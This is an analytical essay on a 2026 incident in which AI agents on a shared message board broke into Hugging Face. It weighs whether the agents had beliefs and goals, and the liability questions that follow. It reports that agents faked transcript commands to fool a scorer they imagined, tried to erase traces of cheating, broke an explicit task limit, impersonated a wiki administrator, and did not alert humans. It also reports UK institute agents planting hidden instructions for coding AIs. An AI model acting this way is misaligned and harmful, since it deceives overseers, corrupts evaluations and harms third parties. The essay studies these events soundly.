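The agents could have passed on the first night by submitting flags they had calculated. One of them captured its flag from the target program and told the board that it matched the calculated one, so they knew the calculation worked. But the instructions did not allow this method, and the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect a check on how they had got the flag. They concluded that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had calculated the answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never built this check.

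For several days, hundreds of agents worked to deceive a reader that did not exist. They tried to swap impossible target programs for easier ones and to make transcripts show commands that had never run. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had already seen their calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find it in the transcript. Poisoned agents looked for ways to erase it, and agents with clean transcripts were sometimes warned not to look at their flags. When one clean agent asked whether it could use a faked command to pass, another advised it to practise on something other than the flag first.

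Suppose a man runs for a bus at ten to five because he thinks the last one leaves at five. It actually leaves at six, so the real timetable gives him no reason to run. We need his mistaken belief and his aim of getting home to explain why he does. Similarly, the real scorer gave the agents no reason to fake anything. If we assume they aimed to pass and believed someone would read their transcripts, we can predict that they would work on the transcripts and that clean and poisoned agents would behave differently.

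The actual scorer would have rewarded the agents for submitting the flag and stopping, so their behavior is hard to explain as simply doing whatever earned a reward. Saying instead that they did what would have earned a reward if their information had been right already attributes a belief and a goal to them.

A complete mechanical description would do better. Someone who could calculate every step inside the model would predict the same mistake, because the calculation would start from the instructions and the paper, not the scorer's code. In practice, the only way to do that calculation is to run the model. The simpler rule that a model produces likely text is as uninformative here as it was about the discount repair. To predict faked commands from that rule, one has to add that the likely text is what someone trying to pass would write, which reintroduces the goal.

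A sceptic can fairly reply that acting on false information is not enough to show that a system has beliefs, since no system responds to facts it has no access to. A thermostat with a lamp next to it will switch off the heating in a cold room, and we can explain this without saying that it believes the room is warm. But the thermostat has only one response to the false reading. The agents' mistaken assumption affected what they built, what they avoided looking at and what they told newcomers, which is the variety that Bennett's unity condition requires.

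The agents also tried to find out more about the scorer, whereas a thermostat cannot check its thermometer. One recruit's trip-wire sent back the beginning of the command that ran it, and later agents used this to make their own trip-wires more precise.

Habit is a more serious rival explanation. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide cheating from an evaluator. If training gave the agents a general habit of tampering after they cheated, they might have done much of this regardless of what they expected the scorer to check. One could test this by telling new agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that believed this and aimed to pass would submit the calculated flag and stop, while agents with the habit would keep tampering.

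Neither report describes such a test, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the persistent model themselves. For now, the best evidence against the habit explanation is the behaviour of the clean agents, because a habit of covering up after cheating doesn't explain why an agent would take care not to see its own flag.

The belief explanation doesn't easily account for the agents' lack of interest in disguising their chains of thought. A scorer with access to the full transcripts could have read their plans to deceive it there. One agent wrote that its thoughts might not be logged, and if the others assumed the same, their behaviour makes sense. But if we add a new belief whenever the explanation doesn't fit, no behaviour could ever count against it, as with Dennett's lectern. In this case the added belief does appear in a transcript, but one agent's remark is weak evidence of what the others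 assumed.

### What the agents' words can show

Much of the fascination with the incident comes from how the agents wrote. When one found the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." A model trained on human writing would produce such a line then whether or not it had any state resembling excitement, so the exclamation is almost no evidence of a feeling. Reading excitement into it is another example of the ELIZA effect. Some of the apparent feeling also comes from the investigators' wording. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim snippets from chains of thought, so they paraphrased others, and several of the paraphrases contain the label "[Excitement]".

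According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), the board looked eerily like people talking because models calculate in numbers but communicate in English. If the agents had exchanged strings of digits, fewer readers would have thought of a secret society, but the same actions would still need explaining. After one agent confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. Another time, an agent warned the others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four.

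The agents' stated reasons are more useful than their exclamations, but only if those reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what drives the model. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether it appears in the chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. They also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks they hardly ever mentioned it.

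Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a more reassuring result that year in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When problems were hard enough that the models had to write out their intermediate steps, they could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with substantial help, such as a detailed strategy written by a person. Neither paper tested the models that attacked Hugging Face.

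These results suggest trusting the agents' plans more than their stated motives. An agent that spends days on a complicated project needs its written plan to continue, much as the agent in the discount repair needed its note about the invoice function. When a plan comes before an action that matches it, the plan is good evidence of what guided the action. For example, one agent wrote that its trip-wire would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its own task. It then removed the trip-wire minutes before submitting its answer.

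A remark that something "would be altruistic" is different, because the agent can set up a trip-wire without it. The remark may describe what drove the agent, or it may have been added to a decision that had other causes. We could find out only with a removal test, by deleting the sentence and rerunning the agent many times from that point.

### Patel's civilisations

Dwarkesh Patel retold the two reports as a story about three AI "civilizations" that rose and fell between May and July. He compared PHASEONE10841, in the second civilization, to Philip of Macedon, and its successor, PHASEONE[big], to Alexander the Great. (The investigators replaced part of the successor's name with "[big]" because OpenAI wanted it kept secret.) Patel described agents as "giddy with excitement" and PHASEONE10841 as "delighted" by its underground brotherhood. His evidence for the delight was one of the paraphrases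 labelled "[Excitement]".

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a split between readers of the essay who saw the birth of a machine civilisation and those who saw an ordinary security failure. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, praised Patel's account and found the agents' "selflessness" frightening because it would make them hard to fight. Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, thought that years of stories about superintelligent AI escaping human control had primed commentators to react this way. Axios reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had told his followers people would use the essay to campaign against open-source AI.

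Anil Seth shared Christian Catalini's concern that such language misdirects attention, in this case away from OpenAI's lax testing arrangements. He also worried, according to Gizmodo, that it could lead people to conclude that agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. The evidence here doesn't support that conclusion, because the false-belief argument works just as well if the agents feel nothing.

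In an addendum replying to his critics, Patel wrote that he would call an alien species a civilisation if it behaved like this, and that he saw no value in avoiding words such as "intention" when the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". The important question for him is whether smarter models with similar incentives could manipulate the training of their successors, whatever words one uses for them. Answering it means predicting what models would do, and as-if goals are enough for that.

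His defence justifies some of his words better than others. It is much harder to explain why the agents faked commands without saying that they intended to fool the scorer, but "giddy" and "delighted" add nothing to the explanation. The comparison with Alexander is misleading, because Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent only about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

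None of the agents alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that even considered it. Patel also wrote that the Mafia would envy this silence, but a code of silence would require the agents to have someone they could tell. One agent asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered "No user", while another wrote that reporting exposed login details was not its task. Neither response suggests loyalty to a conspiracy, though it is worrying that the agents didn't look for a way to report what was happening.

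There is more evidence for the claim that agents sacrificed themselves, but sceptics pointed out that many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned and so had little to lose. One with a large budget left wrote that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero" before agreeing to end its run. Patel's best counterexample is an agent that promised to risk its run, then tried to delay by two hours. In its chain of thought, it wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently did.

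Even this agent thought an earlier mistake had reduced its chances, so by its own estimate it was sacrificing less than it seems. The trip-wires are better evidence that agents would accept some risk to help others, because setting one up put an agent's score at risk even if it expected to pass.

Alex Mallen, who had found human terms hard to avoid, helped Patel with the essay but did not take part in the investigation. In an interview with Axios, he compared earlier cheating by AI systems to students looking at an answer sheet. This time, he said, it was as if the entire class had secretly planned to break into the teacher's office after school and rewrite their answers. The evidence supports the aim and the cooperation in his comparison, which doesn't mention feelings or empires.

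Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would prefer a drier account, like the reports investigators write after a plane crash. Such an account would be less giddy, but it would still include beliefs and goals. If pilots fly into a mountain because they think they are somewhere else, an investigator can't explain the crash without saying what they thought and where they were trying to go.

### AI read most of the transcripts

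The scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so their report can't confirm which objectives were trained dispositions. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that this might explain why these agents acted on requests from the board. If an agent treated those requests as instructions, its goal in the attack was closer to an assigned one than a derived one, although another agent had assigned it.

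The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and checked what they could by hand. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often accepted the agent's viewpoint without question, and they worry that its summaries describe the agents' reasoning too charitably or make their coordination look too impressive. The figures on why agents joined the attack come from this analysis, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have read motives into the transcripts before any human saw them, an error that the ELIZA charge usually attributes to human readers.

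The false-belief argument is less exposed to this problem. The scorer's design settles whether OpenAI built a check on transcripts, and the agents' attempts to get past such a check left traces. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain faked commands. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, although they could have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, but it may be referring to different records.

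OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report before publication. Wijk and colleagues say in a note that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### The UK institute's tests

In the same month, agents at the UK AI Security Institute also took unsanctioned action against outsiders. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful. The institute found 19 unsanctioned acts in 10 of the 122 runs it examined, or about 8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

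Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the runs involved seven models and that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's acts came from a single run. The other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, but we can't tell whether it usually behaved this way without knowing its total number of runs.

The agents' acts included contacting real people with malicious files and planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. The institute considered one sequence by Mythos 5 its clearest example of an agent acting against a real person in a sustained, potentially deceptive way without specific instructions to do so. If the agent did deceive someone, the deception was therefore not an assigned goal, but it could have been a derived goal or a trained disposition.

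The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they had not escaped. Some agents left behind accounts and materials that later ones could reuse, but there is no report of a message board with hundreds of users, so an agent can evidently exceed the limits of its task without a large group urging it to.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". In stories about genies, a person makes a wish and the genie grants it in a disastrous way. The comparison fits reasonably well when an agent pursues an assigned goal by badly chosen means. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because a genie follows the wish literally, whereas OpenAI's agents broke an explicit condition of their task, which was to use only the named flaw.

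The 112 runs without unsanctioned acts don't show that those agents lacked goals, because an agent that can solve a puzzle by permitted means has no reason to try anything else. Knowing how many of those agents failed would be more informative. An agent that stopped when it ran out of permitted methods would have kept to a limit that PHASEONE10841 crossed when it faced an impossible puzzle.

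## Whether literal goals shift responsibility from people

Much of the hostility to talk of agents' goals comes from a fear that it will let people escape blame. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to get in, OpenAI seems to have an excuse, much as a father might say that his grown-up son makes his own choices. This fear gives people a motive to deny that agents have goals, whatever the experiments show. But the excuse also requires that an agent's having a goal takes responsibility away from the people who built and ran it, and that separate claim is weak.

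### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he took a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. According to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he replied that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they have "wills and desires of their own". He said companies had sometimes announced that their agents had escaped their control, but audit trails (logs of what people requested and what the system did) later showed the agents following instructions.

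The conservative site Townhall (2026) printed more of Ferguson's answer, including a joke he had seen online in which a man orders his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it reports that it has done so. Ferguson concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) interprets him as accusing companies of using human-like language to avoid liability.

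Ferguson limited his claim to "a lot of these circumstances", but it does not fit the best-documented one. In his joke, the computer hacks the website it was told to hack. In the July case, OpenAI had told its agents to use one named flaw in a practice target, but agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how their work would be marked. Some of them wrote that this attack was outside what the user had authorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, goes further and writes that no human at any leading AI company even suggested that agents hack victims.

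Comparing an agent to a hammer also excuses some of the people Ferguson might want to hold responsible. When a man breaks a window with a hammer, we blame him and not the company that made it. OpenAI both made and ran the agents in the attack, so the distinction between maker and user did not matter there. But suppose the online shop's agent broke into a supplier's database while repairing the discount. The comparison would have us blame the programmer, who never asked for a break-in, and not the company that trained the agent.

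As a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued that the agency stretched its authority by penalising a developer because other people might use a general tool to deceive. So calling a system a tool doesn't reliably move blame towards its developer.

### Advice on wording

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) that the phrase "AI makes a decision" confuses a program's output with somebody's choice to act on it. It wants lawmakers to keep "decide" for people and institutions, and to use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems. It also wants them to name the contractor that uses a face-matching program, the developer that trained it, and the threshold for a match, instead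 of writing that "AI verifies identity".

This is good advice about face matching. Somebody chose how similar two photographs must be to count as a match, and a traveller whom the police wrongly stop has a complaint against whoever set that threshold.

This advice is harder to follow for agents. Brookings writes that people, not AI systems, choose the objectives, which is true of assigned goals. But nobody at OpenAI chose the objective of fooling the scorer, and none of the recommended verbs covers what the agents did to pursue it. An official could write that they "generated false records", but that phrase would also describe a computer with a broken clock. It leaves out what the records were for, which the official would need to know to prevent a repeat.

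The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, took a firmer line on 23 September 2026, when it posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" (quoted in Landymore 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a stylebook should make such confident metaphysical claims. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs clearly think. Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind, the philosopher who defends "shallow" beliefs and desires, noted that an AP film review could describe the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He said people use such words all the time without meaning them literally.

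All three work for companies that make AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but Shevlin's point is sound. The AP listed "feel" and "want" together, although an agent can want something in the as-if or functional sense without feeling anything.

The AP's practical advice applies whether or not AI agents literally have goals. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), the AP also asked journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. A reporter can do all of that and still write that an agent was trying to fool a scorer.

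In her column, Anika Collier Navaroli illustrates her case with a young relative who got an iPad onto a hotel's Wi-Fi before she had unpacked. The child knew from an earlier holiday that the password needed only a last name and a room number. Navaroli asks whether this small agent had gone "wild" or escaped containment, and answers that it was just a child with good pattern recognition "and a ton of motivation".

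She is right that "escaped containment" would be absurd, but that is because the hotel had chosen a password that any returning guest would know. A motivated child still has a goal in the full sense. If the child had run up a bill, the adults would have had to sort it out with the hotel, and they could have done so without denying that the child wanted to play *Roblox*.

### Interns and dogs

Goedecke also considers whether an AI has a mind entirely unrelated to whether its developer is to blame. If a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face as part of their project, he writes, nobody would have to argue that the interns were mindless in order to blame OpenAI. The same reasoning applies to a dog, which, unlike an intern, has no contract and cannot follow written instructions. The dog may want the postman off the path as much as any animal wants anything, but an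 owner who left the gate open is still responsible for the bite.

What someone was trying to do can affect who is liable for the harm they cause. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but in American law an employer can often avoid this if the employee was acting purely for his own purposes. If an intern broke into Hugging Face to read his ex-girlfriend's messages, OpenAI could argue that this had nothing to do with his job. That argument would not help OpenAI much in the July case, because its agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set.

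An agent also differs from an intern, whom a prosecutor can charge and a victim can sue. The agent has no money and no legal standing, so if a court assigned it part of the blame, the victim would lose that share of the compensation.

A goal can increase the responsibility of the people in charge. An owner who knows that his dog attacks postmen is more responsible for a bite than one whose dog had never been aggressive. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, applies similar reasoning to AI companies. He argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they could, and that after further incidents no company can. Evidence that training has left agents disposed to pass tests by any available means is a similar warning. Someone suing a developer might therefore want to prove that its agent had a stable functional goal, while the developer might prefer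 to describe the incident as a freak malfunction.

Sceptics can reply that people should assign blame this way but don't. Someone who reads that "the agents decided to attack" pictures the agents, and the sentence doesn't mention a manager. According to Brookings, human-like language can shift perceived agency away from developers, but the research it describes is mainly about trust and reliance. Realistic voices and named personas make people trust a system more, but someone can trust a chatbot too much and still blame the company when it goes wrong.

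A direct test would describe the same events to different readers in different words. Johnson reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that anyone who replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the attack would be left with something like an indictment containing a confession. Ohm's substitution changes the facts as well as the wording, since employees can commit crimes. A better test would keep the agents in both versions and change only the verbs. One group would read that the agents "tried to fool the scorer" and the other that they "produced text that altered the record", and researchers would ask both groups how much OpenAI was to blame.

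Careless wording can misstate who is liable. In October 2026, MeriTalk ran the headline *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, but according to the article, the bill would make the agents' operators and developers liable.

### Civil claims

Air Canada once tried something close to the excuse that sceptics fear. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website while looking for flights. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, records that the chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later told him the airline did not allow this. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, but he still got no refund, so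 he took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", in a passage quoted in Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The words "in effect" show that the separate-entity claim was the tribunal's reading of the airline's argument, though later accounts often present it as the argument itself.

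Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website. According to Lerners' *It was my chatbot, not me*, he found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on misleading information it had negligently given him. Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot was trying to do anything. The airline would ordinarily have been liable if a human clerk had given the same wrong answer, so making the chatbot more like a person would not have helped the airline's argument. The decision is limited because a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and because this chatbot only answered a question, whereas an agent can take a long series of actions that nobody requested.

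California dealt with more autonomous systems by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a claim by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to systems that produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That definition does not specify whose objectives they are, but even if a court found that they were the agent's own, the defendant still could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

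The statute leaves other defences in place. If the shop's agent broke into a supplier's database and the supplier sued the developer, the developer could not argue that the agent had acted by itself, but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in or that the shop was partly at fault for switching off a safeguard. In a letter on the website of the University of San Diego (2025), supporters described the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed should be the law. If that is right, the bill changed few outcomes, though victims no longer have to argue about machine autonomy.

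Lawyers and regulators responding to the 2026 incidents have also targeted companies. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had violated the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, rather than money (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan. At a panel in October, the former FTC official Aaron Rieke told companies that lawyers were coming for them, not for the model (Keith 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*).

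### Hacking law and intent

Companies are harder to hold liable under criminal law, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current Act for these hacks.

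The July transcripts show the difficulty. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. Some agents wrote that the user had not authorised the attack, which is almost exactly what a prosecutor would need to prove about such a person. But nobody can prosecute an agent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

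Even here, where an agent's goals come closest to excusing its maker, OpenAI's defence would be its staff's lack of intent. The agents' goals add nothing to that defence, because the staff would have the same one if a faulty backup program with no goals had got into Hugging Face's servers.

Lawmakers can close this gap without deciding what agents want. Panellists pointed out in October that some criminal statutes already require only recklessness. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness.

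The AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill behind the MeriTalk headline, comes from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. A court could apply this rule by looking only at what the developer knew and did. The rule for operators, in MeriTalk's summary, covers people who knowingly run "an AI agent that recklessly causes" damage by hacking. If the final text also attaches the recklessness to the agent, judges will have to decide what it means for software to be reckless, and the operator's liability will depend on their answer.

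### "Misused" and "rogue"

The usual short descriptions of these incidents each omit something an investigator needs to know. If she starts from "someone misused the tool", she will look for the person who chose the break-in, but in the Hugging Face attack nobody chose it. She could read every instruction, find them all proper and close the case without learning that training had rewarded agents for this kind of probing.

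Saying "the agent went rogue" leaves out the people who switched off the safety mechanisms and left the agents a route to the internet. The phrase fits some other incidents even less well than this one. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes security breaches by Anthropic's models during testing. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the open internet, although the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A model that relied on those instructions could have attacked a real company's server believing it was part of the exercise. Neither "misused" nor "rogue" would then describe what happened, and it would be more useful to ask who checked the connection.

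Talk of rogue agents can also distract from what a company does after an incident. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. The agents' goals may explain their use of the wiki, but not OpenAI's apparent silence about it.

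Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Yet the same article reports that the agents impersonated one of the wiki's administrators by replacing a letter in his username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one, and it discusses the agents' "goal" at Hugging Face. Those words describe what the agents did without excusing OpenAI, and Techdirt can still ask why OpenAI waited so long to tell anyone.
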